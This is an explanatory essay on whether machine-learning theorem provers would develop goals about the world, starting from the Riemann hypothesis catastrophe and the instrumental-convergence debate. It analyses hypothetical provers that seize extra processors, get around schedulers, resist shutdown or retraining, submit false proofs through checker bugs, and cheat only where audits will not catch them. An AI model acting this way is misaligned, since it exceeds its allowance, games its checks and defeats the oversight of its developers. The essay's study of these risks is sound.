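# Whether trained research and theorem-proving systems would hold goals about the world

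## What it would mean for a theorem prover to have a goal about the world

The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe is a thought experiment in AI safety. Someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture from 1859 that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. More computing power would help, so the AI converts the matter of the solar system into computers, killing all humans in the process.

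A theorem prover takes a mathematical statement and outputs a proof of it. Developers now build these systems with machine learning, giving a program many statements to prove and reinforcing the outputs that a checker accepts. Some writers on AI hold that a capable enough prover would come to care about the state of the world, particularly how much computation exists in it, because more computation means more proofs. Others hold that training on outputs, one attempt at a time, produces habits that end with the task, or that it does so only where designers build in that limit. Much of the disagreement depends on what "a goal about the world" could mean for a program that mostly writes mathematics.

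### Where the scenario comes from

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length design document for what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the scenario under its present name. In a glossary note, Yudkowsky recalled first hearing this version, in slightly different words, from Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) described a conversation from around 1990, when Minsky chaired the engineer Eric Drexler's doctoral committee. Minsky remarked that turning the resources of the universe into computers is a potential subgoal of a machine trying to play perfect chess. Drexler had probably met the Riemann version long before 2015, since he had supplied a line of praise for the front of Yudkowsky's book, so his different example suggests that he was drawing on his own memory. Neither man cites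 anything that Minsky wrote. Minsky very likely voiced the general idea, but only Yudkowsky's recollection links him to the Riemann hypothesis in particular, and retellings that present this link as fact omit that uncertainty.

The verb has also changed. Yudkowsky's AI has to "solve" the hypothesis. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, first used "solve" too, but the editor who wrote it later changed the verb to "prove". The change matters a little because, if the hypothesis is false, a machine with the goal of solving it could stop once it found a counterexample, while a machine with the goal of proving it would search forever.

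The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a case of infrastructure profusion. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Infrastructure profusion*, which cites pages 122 to 125 of the book, uses the term for a failure in which an AI turns large parts of the accessible universe into infrastructure for some goal, and humanity loses its long-term potential as a result. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 12*, Bostrom discusses the Riemann case alongside a machine that maximises paperclips, and the danger extends even to goals that look self-limiting.

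Yudkowsky did not predict this catastrophe, but he described two ways it could happen. In the first, an AI has broader goals, such as carrying out citizens' requests, and tries to settle the hypothesis as a means to them, but looks too few steps ahead to notice that converting the solar system would defeat the purpose of the request. He thought this unlikely because an AI able to carry out the conversion would be able to notice the problem, and smaller mistakes of the same kind would turn up in the laboratory first. In the second, the builders make settling the hypothesis the AI's final goal, perhaps its only one, which he called "sheer gibbering stupidity".

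In either case, the builders put goals into the machine, but nobody writes a goal into a trained prover. Developers choose what to reward, and any goals the prover ends up with are a by-product. Because it is rewarded only for proofs, its situation looks uncomfortably like the one Yudkowsky thought stupid, but whether it would come to have a goal of proving things is an open question. In the same paper as the chess anecdote, Drexler gave "superintelligent theorem provers" as an example of a narrow specialist, a tool that computes with whatever resources its users assign and finishes by delivering an answer.

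### Proofs, checkers and rewards

A formal proof is an argument in a language so exact that a program can check every step. That program is a proof checker, and the small core of it that has the last word is its kernel. Most current provers write their proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Here is a complete theorem in Lean, proof included:

```lean
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
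```

Everything before the sign `:=` is the statement that, for any propositions p and q, "q and p" follows from evidence h for "p and q". Everything after the sign is the proof. `h.2` is the second half of the evidence, which is evidence for q, and `h.1` is the first half, which is evidence for p. The angle brackets combine the two, in that order, into evidence for "q and p". The kernel would reject `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` because it puts evidence for p where the statement requires evidence for q. The verdict depends only on the text, not on who wrote it, how long it took or what it was for.

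A prover's policy is the trained mapping from its input so far (the statement, its own earlier steps, any error messages) to its next output. In training, the prover receives a statement and makes one bounded attempt to prove it, called an episode. At the end, the checker accepts or rejects the proof, and a program converts that result into a number called the reward, such as 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for a rejected one. The environment then resets, and the prover receives the next statement. Between episodes, or batches of them, the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make outputs like the rewarded ones more probable.

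Write θ for those parameters, x for a statement, y for the text that the prover outputs in reply, and R(x, y) for the reward. Training pushes up the average

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)],

where x ranges over the training statements and y over the policy's outputs for x. Nothing in J refers to how the policy arrives at y. Two provers that output the same texts with the same probabilities have the same J, whatever goes on inside them. Their parameters may still respond differently to further training, and training may reach one kind of inside much more easily than another, so it does not follow that every inside is equally likely. It follows only that the score cannot tell them apart.

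### Knowing about the world and acting on it

Arguments about provers often conflate three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the system represents the world, meaning that its internal states carry information about things outside mathematics. A prover that began as a language model almost certainly does, because it learned from text about data centres, prices and people. But a system can represent the world, and affect it, without having a goal about it. A weather model represents the atmosphere in detail and its forecasts affect umbrella sales, but those sales play no part in how it computes a forecast.

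A further claim is that the system chooses its outputs for their effects on the world. A heating controller does this in a small way if it predicts the room's temperature under each setting and picks the setting that comes closest to the target. One can test for this by changing the predicted effect of an output and leaving everything else alone. If the controller receives a signal that a window is about to open, it changes its output because the same setting would now lead to a different temperature. A weather-forecasting program would issue the same forecast even if every umbrella shop in the country closed, although the closures would change how people could respond to it.

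Further still is the claim that the system cares about the world after the task ends. Our heating controller might look one hour ahead and give no weight at all to anything later. A goal whose satisfaction depends on what happens after the episode is a beyond-episode goal. A system that cares only about the present step or episode, and gives up nothing now for gains after it, is myopic. ("Caring" and "wanting" are shorthand here for which predicted outcomes make a difference to the outputs, and imply nothing about feelings.)

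The Riemann catastrophe requires a machine that steers the world over a long period. A prover's knowledge of what a data centre is would be only very weak evidence that it would do this. The scenario requires a world-directed goal, which is a disposition to choose outputs for their predicted effects on the world outside the task. The opposite is a task-bounded disposition, which produces outputs that meet the task's standard and involves no preference about anything beyond the task.

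### Four dispositions behind the same proofs

Imagine a training set-up in which the prover can do nothing except send Lean text to a checker without bugs. The only way to earn reward is to write a valid proof. At least four dispositions would lead a competent prover to write it:

1. The prover produces proof-like steps with no goal. Given the statement and the steps so far, it outputs the sort of step that training has made probable there.
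2. The prover wants this proof accepted, in this episode, by any route.
3. The prover wants reward across episodes, later ones as well as this one.
4. The prover wants the theorem settled, or theorems proved, as a fact about the world.

Disposition 1 is task-bounded and disposition 4 is a world-directed goal. Dispositions 2 and 3 are harder to place, because acceptance and reward are events inside a computer. Any goal that a system with either disposition had about the rest of the world would be instrumental, meaning that the system would pursue it only because it helped to bring about acceptance or reward.

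Suppose the developers now give the prover a command line. The prover has an hour to prove a hard statement. After fifty minutes it has no proof and about a one-in-ten chance of finishing in time. It could use one command to rent more processors on the laboratory's account. They would be available in five minutes and would raise the chance to three in ten. A cheaper offer would provide the same processors for a month, starting tomorrow. The prover has also found a bug that would make the checker accept a false proof. Its instructions don't mention renting processors or the bug.

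| Disposition | Processors in five minutes | Processors tomorrow | False proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No goal | Rents only from habit | Rents only from habit | Submits only from habit |
| 2. Acceptance in this episode | Rents, unless a surer route is open | Ignores the offer | Submits |
| 3. Reward across episodes | Rents, if it expects no larger loss later | Rents, if later episodes can use them | Submits, if it expects no larger loss later |
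| 4. Theorem settled | Rents | Rents, whoever will use them | Has no use for it as a proof |

A prover with disposition 1 outputs whatever training has made probable after fifty minutes of failed steps, most likely another lemma or the same failed step again. But if earlier episodes included the rental command, and reward tended to follow, then training strengthened the command and the prover will issue it. Yudkowsky gives an example of a similar habit. A programmer asks an AI for the time between 6:22 and 6:53 every evening for eight weeks, then one day asks at 7:13, and the AI answers "Six-thirteen". Renting is therefore weak evidence of a goal. A better test would be to break the command so that no processors ever arrive. A prover that rents to get processors should stop once it has seen that none arrive, whereas a habit may well persist. This test can still mislead, because training can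 also instil a habit of dropping commands that fail.

The quick rental would raise the chance of acceptance by twenty percentage points, so a prover with disposition 2 would take it if it had no better option. Exploiting the bug is better, because it makes acceptance nearly certain and needs no extra processors. This would be reward hacking, which means obtaining reward by a route the designers did not intend. A false proof works as well as a true one for this prover, because only acceptance counts. Tomorrow's processors are worth nothing to it, however cheap they are. Once the checker has accepted a proof, the prover has no reason to keep or cancel a lease. But this all depends on the one-hour limit. If the attempt ended only with acceptance, and the checker had no bug, the same disposition would give the prover a reason to keep acquiring processors for as long as the proof took.

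A prover with disposition 3 would accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Suppose arranging tomorrow's lease would use up the last ten minutes, forfeiting at most a three-in-ten chance of a reward of 1. If the month covers a hundred episodes, and the processors raise the chance of success in each by two in ten, the lease adds about 20 to the expected reward. The prover would also rent after it had solved the statement, when one with disposition 2 would have nothing left to do. But if the developers are likely to notice the bill and take away its tools, the expected loss may be larger than 20. The prover would then not run the command, and would behave exactly like a prover with disposition 1 that never picked up the habit.

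A prover with disposition 4 wants the theorem settled and values reward only as a means to that. It need not find the proof itself. In Yudkowsky's account of generic goal systems, another entity with the same goals serves just as well as oneself, and a prover that wants the theorem settled could just as well rent processors for a rival program. A false proof that exploits a bug in the checker would leave the theorem unsettled, though the prover might still submit one if acceptance would win it more time or better tools. Mathematicians would most like a colleague to have this attitude, which is also the one at work in the Riemann scenario.

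How far such a prover would go depends on exactly what it wants. If it wants theorems proved without limit, there is always another theorem. Wanting one particular theorem settled looks like a finite goal. Yudkowsky pointed out that some goals are once-off, meaning that no later event can undo them, and that a system which has fulfilled such a goal gains nothing more from continuing to exist. But *Superintelligence 12* gives a version of Bostrom's point about self-limiting goals, in which a machine that wants only ten paperclips, and has apparently made them, can always do slightly better by becoming more certain that there are ten. A prover could likewise re-check an accepted proof on machine after machine, in case the kernel has an error. This applies only if the prover keeps maximising the probability of success and gives no weight to the resources it uses. If 99.9 per cent certainty is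 enough for it, or it gives appreciable weight to the processors it uses, it soon has reason to release them.

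## The case that a capable prover would care about the world

A prover that wants a theorem settled has a reason to acquire computers, while a prover that merely writes likely next steps does not. Anyone who argues that capable provers would care about the world therefore has to show that a goal such as "this theorem is settled" leads to an interest in the world's processors, and that training would produce a system with such a goal. The argument for the first claim is strong and almost twenty years old, but the argument for the second is much more open to doubt.

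### From a theorem to a data centre

Finding a hard proof requires search. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the prover has 100 plausible options at each step. That makes 10⁴⁰ possible sequences, far too many for any computer to try. A well-trained policy might narrow the options to three per step, which leaves about 3.5 billion sequences. A computer can try that many, but each one still takes processor time, and every extra step in the proof triples the number.

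A system that needs compute would not necessarily seek it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, so it develops a subgoal of getting more, which could lead it to break into other people's computers. It resists being unplugged because it would win no games once unplugged. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently. It would even resist being changed to want to play checkers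 as well, because it would then play less chess.

The same reasoning applies to a machine that wants theorems settled. It would want processors and to keep running. If its developers planned to retrain it to write software, it would have a reason to prevent that too. Omohundro also expects such systems to make their algorithms more efficient, but a more efficient system may still want more processors. When a theorem is still far out of reach, a faster search makes each extra processor more useful, because the same hour of computing gives a larger chance of success.

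In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom generalised the point with his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue certain intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these aims serve many different final goals. KIT's *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a seminar outline of the book's central argument, lists two companion claims. The first is that a system's intelligence does not determine what it ultimately wants, so a brilliant machine could want nothing but theorems. The second is that a superintelligence would be able to bring any resources on Earth under its control. Infrastructure profusion, the failure that Bostrom illustrates with the Riemann hypothesis, depends on all three claims. The last is needed because a prover could want every processor in the world without being able to take control of them.

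### How much compute is enough

A simple model shows how strong the wish for compute would be. Let C be the compute that the prover spends, and suppose that each unit has the same small chance of turning up the proof, however much the prover has already spent. The chance of success is then

P(C) = 1 − exp(−C/C₀),

where C₀ is the average amount of compute that success takes. P is 63% at C₀, 86% at 2C₀ and 95% at 3C₀. It passes 99.99% before 10C₀ and never reaches 100%. A system that wants the proof and counts no cost will always prefer more compute, although the gains soon become tiny. (Real searches are less regular than this. A prover may lack an idea that no amount of sampling would supply, in which case the curve flattens out early.)

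Counting the cost of compute changes this a great deal. Suppose the prover values a proof at V dollars and C₀ of compute costs K dollars. If K is less than V, the prover does best to spend K × ln(V/K) dollars and then stop. For a proof worth $1,000,000 and a C₀ that costs $50,000, it spends about $150,000 and has a 95% chance of success. If C₀ costs $2,000,000, it does not start. However hard the theorem is, the best amount to spend is never more than 37% of V, or $368,000 here. So a prover that puts an appreciable price on compute would give up on even the Riemann hypothesis rather than consume the solar system to prove it.

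However, the price has to be part of the prover's own goal. A system that cares only about the theorem won't care about the laboratory's electricity bill. The goal also has to count more than the money the prover pays, because using stolen processors would add nothing to that total.

A deadline has a more mixed effect. It removes the reason to build up resources for later, but strengthens the reason to take whatever is available immediately. Without a deadline, a single processor would eventually get through 10C₀ if nobody switched it off, so the main threat to the proof would be interruption. Suppose the prover needs 100 days on average to find a proof, and that a shutdown, equally likely on any day, also comes after 100 days on average. The chance that the proof comes first is one half. Doubling the number of processors raises that chance to two thirds, and so does halving the rate of shutdowns.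 For this kind of planner, protection from interruption is another way of getting compute, which helps to explain why Omohundro's drives occur together.

Suppose a scheduler gives the prover a fixed budget of a tenth of C₀, enough for a just under 10% chance of finding a proof. If the prover's goal is to settle the theorem, it has a reason to get around the scheduler, because more compute would raise its chance of success. It has no such reason if its goal is to find a proof within that budget, because a proof found with extra compute would not count.

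Even a prover that wanted to get around the scheduler might not try. Suppose its allotment is 3C₀, which gives a 95% chance of success, and it could seize 10C₀ at a 10% risk that someone notices and stops it before it finds anything. Seizing the processors would lower its chance of success to about 90%. Now suppose the theorem is much harder, so that the allotment is only a hundredth of C₀ and gives a 1% chance. A plan to seize C₀ that works half the time would raise that chance to about 32%. On this model, the danger comes mainly from problems that are far too hard for the resources a system legitimately has, such as the famous open conjectures.

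How long a prover keeps re-checking a finished proof also depends on the cost of each re-check. Suppose it estimates a one-in-a-million chance of an undetected error, and an independent re-check would catch nine errors in ten. For a proof worth $1,000,000, the first re-check is worth at most 90 cents, the second 9 cents and the third less than a cent. If a re-check costs 5 cents, the prover runs two and stops. If it costs nothing, the prover always has a reason to run another. The re-checks also have to be independent. Running the same kernel again may catch a memory fault but won't catch a bug in the kernel, so a prover concerned about undetected errors would want to write new checkers as well as run old ones.

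### Where the goal would come from

All this arithmetic concerns a system that already wants the theorem settled. The case still needs its second argument, about what training produces.

Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik and colleagues (2019) gave the standard version of this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it does no such search. Training searches through possible parameter settings in this way, and it may arrive at a policy that also searches, with an objective of its own. They think this is more likely when the task is varied, because a compact search procedure can handle situations that a set of learned habits would not cover. Theorem proving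 seems to be such a task, since a prover keeps meeting statements it has never seen.

Nothing guarantees that the learned objective matches the reward. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a system trained to find the door in a maze, where every door in training is red. The reward fits the goal of reaching doors and the goal of reaching red things equally well. Finding out which goal the system learned would require testing it in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. For a prover trained with a sound checker, "no steps of this proof remain open", "the checker accepts this file" and "the theorem is settled" all come true together in training, so the reward fits all three goals.

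Charlie Steiner applied this kind of reasoning to provers in a 2022 thread on LessWrong. Someone had asked how an AI could be dangerous if it had learned only to turn formal statements into machine-readable proofs. They had already considered bugs in the proof checker, human misuse, and a system that somehow learns about the outside world and shapes its outputs to gain computing power or easier questions. Steiner answered that a prover that popped into existence exactly to specification would be much less dangerous than one made with machine learning. He wrote that training might produce an agent whose preferences about proving theorems generalise into preferences about the real world. He saw no reason for those preferences to be limited to which theorems people ask it to prove. If information about the world then leaked in, he expected the agent to exploit weaknesses in its hardware, software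 and users.

Steiner claims only that this might happen. The maze example supports that claim, but it equally supports the opposite outcome, in which the prover learns to search for a proof with no open steps and never acquires a preference about anything else. To think the worldly goal more likely, we need a reason why training would produce it more easily. The best available reason is probably that many provers begin as language models, which have already learned what it means for mathematicians to settle a conjecture. But those provers could also learn the formal goal, which is closer to what they work on at every step.

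In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue more generally that training a system to succeed at hard tasks tends to make it behave as though it wants things, because a system that keeps steering towards a result despite obstacles will succeed more often. One of their examples is an OpenAI model that, in a hacking exercise, got a broken target server running so that it could complete the task. The book's online supplement treats consciousness as a separate matter. On this view, a prover that finds another route when a lemma fails already behaves a little as though it wants something. But a prover could be very persistent in searching for a proof and still make no effort to secure processors to run on.

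The book also argues that trained systems end up with wants that nobody chose, and compares training with natural selection. Yudkowsky had drawn the same comparison in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, an online discussion, when a reader asked whether he would destroy the world if he were superintelligent. The reply, which the reader took to be Yudkowsky's, was that he would do so only from the perspective of natural selection. Over millions of generations, natural selection had optimised his ancestors to spread their genes, and he did not care about that at all.

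Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has argued that animal breeding is a better comparison, because breeders choose the traits they select for and often get them. A reader who later pressed MIRI on this objection found no answer in the supplement's material for the relevant chapter. The objection is a good one against the claim that training can never instil the wants developers intend. It is less reassuring about provers, because breeders get docile dogs by selecting for docility, and rewarding proofs doesn't select for any comparable trait.

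### What Yudkowsky and Soares say about provers

The fullest exchange on theorem provers with Yudkowsky and Soares contains no claim that a powerful prover would take over the world for its processors, although many readers learned of the Riemann scenario through Yudkowsky. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced that both men, along with Christiano and others, would answer readers' questions that week, and the answers are in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*.

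An anonymous reader asked why a theorem prover could not help to save the world. The reader suggested that one part of the alignment problem, making sure that a trained system's own objective matches the intended one, might be purely mathematical, in which case a prover could solve it safely without knowing anything about the universe. Yudkowsky replied that if humans could state a theorem whose proof would save the world, "we would be a great deal closer to survival than we are in reality", but that nothing works that way.

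The reader then offered four possible explanations: (1) humans cannot phrase the problem as a theorem, (2) a proof would not help much, (3) the search for a proof is itself dangerous, or (4) the trouble is something else.

The reader had imagined a theorem about a function that takes a description of how actions lead to outcomes and returns an action. Soares replied that if the theorem establishes only that the function picks the best action, given a true description of the world, mathematicians already have such a function in argmax, which picks the option that scores highest. Most of the difficulty lies in the description. Someone would have to model the world at a workable level of detail, calculate what follows from each action and judge how good the results are. Anyone who could do that would have solved alignment already and would hardly need the prover. Soares left open whether a useful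 theorem exists, but said nobody seemed close to finding one.

Another reply chose explanation (1), "with a light side order of #3". Yudkowsky very probably wrote this too, because it challenges the reader to state a theorem about putting two strawberries, identical down to the cell, on a plate without destroying the world, an example that others in the discussion associate with him. The reply also says that the danger from the search doesn't matter, because of (1). These comments grant that a proof search could be dangerous, but they treat the danger as secondary and don't say what it is. The reader's own guess, which differs from the worry that a prover would seek more processors, was that a prover investigating optimisers would have to run things very like optimisers, and one of them might get out of control.

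Soares had come closer to the stronger claim in 2021, in comments on a report about AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He wrote that "good" versions of theorem proving are very close to full artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. If so, arguments about general agents would apply to a sufficiently good prover. But this is a forecast about what proving hard theorems takes, and Soares makes it in passing, without arguing for it in those comments.

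### The planner in the premise

The weakest step in the case is its starting assumption that a trained prover pursues goals by acting in the world. Omohundro says that the drives will appear in systems of any design, but he derives them for "goal-seeking systems" that have goals of this kind. His chess robot wants to win actual games against actual opponents, and it can consider anything a robot might do to win them. It takes little further argument to show that such a planner would be interested in compute, but the derivation doesn't show that a trained prover is one.

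Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical blog post from Utrecht University, reads Omohundro as saying that existing kinds of AI are goal-seeking systems for which the goal always justifies the means. Ordinary chess engines are a counterexample. An engine searches very hard for a win, so it has a goal in a real sense. More processors would help it, but it never tries to get any, because its search covers only legal moves on a board. A prover may likewise search for a sequence of steps that completes a proof. That makes it an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, but gives it no reason to prefer a world with more computers in it.

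Not every goal about the world leads to unlimited growth. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* notes that an AI might have the goal of using as few resources as possible, which would limit its power. Such goals are unusual, and Omohundro's qualifier "unless explicitly counteracted" allows for them. They matter less than the simpler possibility that a prover has no goal about the world at all.

The case is strongest when the task itself includes planning in the world. Suppose a laboratory gives a system six months, a budget and a command line, and asks it to settle the Riemann hypothesis. The system has to decide how to divide processors among approaches, when to rent more and what to do when a machine fails. If training rewards it for doing this well, it learns to search through plans about compute as well as proofs, and the chess engine is no longer a good comparison. The arithmetic would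 then apply to it, unless it also learned to stay within its allotment. A program that receives one statement and returns one Lean file makes no such decisions, and the case still lacks an argument that such a program would go from searching for proofs to caring about computers.

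## The case that training on outputs yields task-bounded dispositions

A program that receives one statement and returns one Lean file can do its task without reasoning about computers. Several writers give reasons to expect that it would never reason about them, however capable it became. They were mostly writing about AI in general, but their arguments fit provers unusually well because a proof is complete once the kernel accepts it, with no need to wait years for the result.

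### Tasks that end

Bostrom holds that intelligence does not determine what a system wants, and that a wide range of wants lead to a search for resources. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) used the first claim to argue against the second. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, it can serve the goal of finishing one small job by a deadline, and a system with that goal has no use for resources that arrive after the deadline. Drexler's example is Google's translation software, which has "no goal beyond translating a given sentence". A much more intelligent translator could have the same goal and translate better. Trying to secure its own survival would only take time away from translating the sentence. Drexler also lists theorem-proving systems among the intelligent systems that are not, in any conventional sense, agents situated in the world.

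Drexler calls such jobs services. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described AI systems as doing something that someone supposedly wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". He still expects companies and other organisations to pursue resources eagerly, with help from AI services. A laboratory that wants the Riemann hypothesis settled might buy a thousand machines even if the prover running on them had no desire for more hardware.

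A six-month project with a budget seems harder to fit into this account, because somebody has to decide when to rent more processors. Drexler would divide the project into smaller jobs. One service could propose lemmas, another could try to prove them, and a third could estimate the value of extra processors. A person, or another service with a spending limit, would then decide whether to rent them. Each job has an end, and none requires a system that has the goal of settling the theorem by whatever means.

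This is a good argument that a superhuman prover needs no goal beyond the proof, but it doesn't show that training wouldn't produce one anyway. As with the maze of red doors, a system that could learn the intended goal may have learned a different one. Drexler partly accepts this. He grants that goal-directed, mind-like systems could emerge by accident as well as by design, and says that how much of the space of possible systems leads to them is a crucial question. He also sees no sharp line between agents and non-agents, and calls for more study of how linked services might start to behave like an agent.

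Drexler presents his model both as a description of how developers build AI and as a recommendation that they continue. If a laboratory ignores the recommendation and trains one system to run a whole project, his argument offers little reassurance about the result. He replies that the laboratory would have little reason to do so, since separate services are easier to build and test and at least as useful. That may be right, but it is a forecast about engineering effort, and developers could find that a single system that does everything is less work.

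### What reward leaves behind

People who expect a theorem prover to develop goals beyond its task often assume that training on reward teaches a system to want reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, describes a dispute over this assumption. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that the assumption is mistaken, and the writer Gwern replied that it holds for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

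On Turner's account, reward is a signal that changes a system's parameters, strengthening the computations that led to it. The system need never think about the signal at all. Consider the theorem about "q and p" again, this time with a proof in steps:

```lean
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The command `constructor` splits the goal into two subgoals, q and p. Each `exact` line proves one of them with half of the hypothesis `h`. When the kernel accepts the proof, training makes these steps more probable in similar situations. This strengthens whatever produced them, perhaps rules like "if the goal has two halves, split it" and "if a hypothesis contains the goal, use it". The proof state contains nothing about reward, and thinking about reward would not have helped the system choose `constructor`, so training is unlikely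 to make such thoughts more common.

Turner would call a system a reward optimiser only if it reliably chose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. To test a prover, one could break the scoring program so that a real proof earns 0 and an empty file earns 1, and tell the prover. A prover that wanted reward would submit the empty file, while one with only strong habits of closing subgoals would submit the proof.

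Like Yudkowsky, Turner compares training to natural selection. So they agree that a prover need not end up wanting its reward, but this doesn't settle what it would want instead.

Turner's argument is compatible with a world-directed goal. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. He expects the training to strengthen computations that steer towards rubbish being put away. A clever robot would refuse to press its own reward button, because doing so would change what it cares about and leave more rubbish on the floor. This robot has a goal about the world and acts to protect it, even though it doesn't want reward. A theorem prover trained in the same way would want theorems to be proved.

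Whether a prover turns out like the robot depends on which computations are active when it succeeds. If it can only send Lean text to a checker, those computations are mostly about hypotheses, lemmas and open subgoals. If it also manages its own processors, some of the computations will be about processors, and success will strengthen those too.

Gwern's objection matters most for provers that search while they run. Turner restricted his claim to training methods that adjust a policy directly, and he accepts that some idealised planners would pursue reward. A prover that estimates how likely each possible next step is to lead to an accepted proof, and picks the best, is choosing steps for their predicted acceptance, which is close to choosing them for reward. But it compares only proof steps, just as a chess engine compares only chess moves. The objection therefore makes it more plausible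 that a prover would aim at acceptance in the present episode, but adds little to the case that it would have goals about the world, such as acquiring a data centre.

Turner has since given up one of his arguments, that a system early in training would not know about reward and so would have no thoughts about it for training to strengthen. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, although he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

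Drexler also notes that when developers train one system on many games, they rescale each game's scores until they give a useful training signal. This would make no sense if the scores measured how much the system valued each result. A finished system also works without any reward, so a prover running on a mathematician's laptop proves theorems just as well as it did in training.

### Coherent about what?

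Coherence arguments offer another reason to expect goals about the world. Suppose a system prefers processor A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each swap it prefers. A trader could keep selling it these swaps, taking three dollars per cycle, until it had no money left. Coherence arguments suggest that a competent system will avoid such losses and act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which is a score for outcomes. A further, more doubtful step is to infer that a maximiser wants resources, so a competent prover will want them too.

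Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected to the last step. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the system could have a utility function that ranks that history above every other. The construction is easy to write down. Let π(h) be what a prover outputs after a history h, and define

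U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

Whatever the prover does, it maximises some utility function U, and so does a program that answers every statement with a blank file. We can't infer from this whether a system wants processors, because U may score only outputs and not the state of the world. Drexler makes a similar point about systems that act only once, which cannot contradict themselves and so are trivially coherent. A prover that returns one file and then resets is close to being such a system.

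*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but holds that he overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, similarly argues that coherence can push systems towards goals without logically requiring them. By goal-directed behaviour she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. She fairly summarises Shah as arguing that a notion of goals that fits every behaviour cannot imply danger, since not all behaviour endangers humanity.

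Training provers on outcomes stops them from going in circles, because it scores what their steps achieve. For example, the Lean command `symm` turns the goal a = b into b = a, and a second `symm` turns it back. A prover that does this repeatedly runs out of time and gets no reward, so it loses the habit. The same training removes the odd utility functions that would favour such circling.

But training can only remove the inconsistencies that it exposes. A prover that never buys processors would get the same reward whether it had circular preferences about them or none. The pressure towards coherence makes it more consistent about proof states. To conclude that it has a goal about the world, one must also show that training scores it on outcomes in the world, or that it would extend this consistency to outcomes it has never encountered. Shah did not claim that powerful systems would lack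 goals. He later came to see goal-directed systems as more likely because he thought that deep reinforcement learning might lead to powerful AI, though it remained unclear to him that such training produces goals.

### Whether anyone needs a long-term planner

Even if training could produce a system that plans years ahead, developers might have little use for one. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if others can assess the resulting product on its own merits, as they can an engineer's bridge design or a scientist's paper. A chief executive's goals are long-term, because nobody can assess a strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. Barak and Edelman expect most of AI's power to come from systems with only short-term goals.

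Their main reason is that the world is too chaotic to reward very deep planning. Beyond some time horizon, even an excellent forecaster does no better than someone using a simple rule of thumb. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm run entirely by AI, and doubt that the second would have much of an advantage. They also cite test scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2 above, yet the executives earned three times as much. This evidence is thin, because the high pay could equally mean that small differences in an executive's judgement are worth a lot, and an entrance examination misses most of what makes someone good at the job.

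A prover's work is an almost perfect example of their short-term kind, since the kernel checks only the text of the proof. But a proof that can be checked in a minute may take years to find. On their definition, settling the Riemann hypothesis is a short-term goal, and a system that pursued it for six months would have plenty of reason to plan ahead, including about its processors. Their argument suggests that nobody needs to build a prover that cares about the next decade, but it gives much less reason to think that a prover on a long project would consider nothing beyond the next lemma.

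Barak and Edelman go further and write that short-term systems "cannot by design have any long-term goals". This is true by definition of a system that has only short-term goals, but a developer who has trained a system on short tasks still has to find out whether its goals are all short-term.

A commenter on their essay described how training on short tasks could accidentally favour longer horizons. In a version adapted to a prover, a checker has a bug that most policies exploit for immediate reward. A month later, an audit finds the false proofs, and the developers train against them. This removes policies that take the immediate reward. As intended, it leaves policies that never cheat, but it also leaves any that avoid cheating only where a later audit would catch it. The second kind has to take account of events long after the episode. The commenter suggested that even if only 5% of systems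 began with long-term goals, this kind of correction could select for them.

Barak and Edelman also argue that a long-term system would probably not have much of an advantage over people helped by good short-term systems. If so, a prover with unwanted ambitions would do limited harm. But even if they are right about who would win, the ambitions are no less likely to arise.

### What extra modelling costs

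The other arguments mostly show that training could avoid producing goals about the world, but the remaining one gives a reason to expect that it will. A policy already has a lot to learn to map proof states to good next steps. It would have to learn even more to model data centres, their owners and the future, and if that extra learning earns no reward, training is unlikely to produce it.

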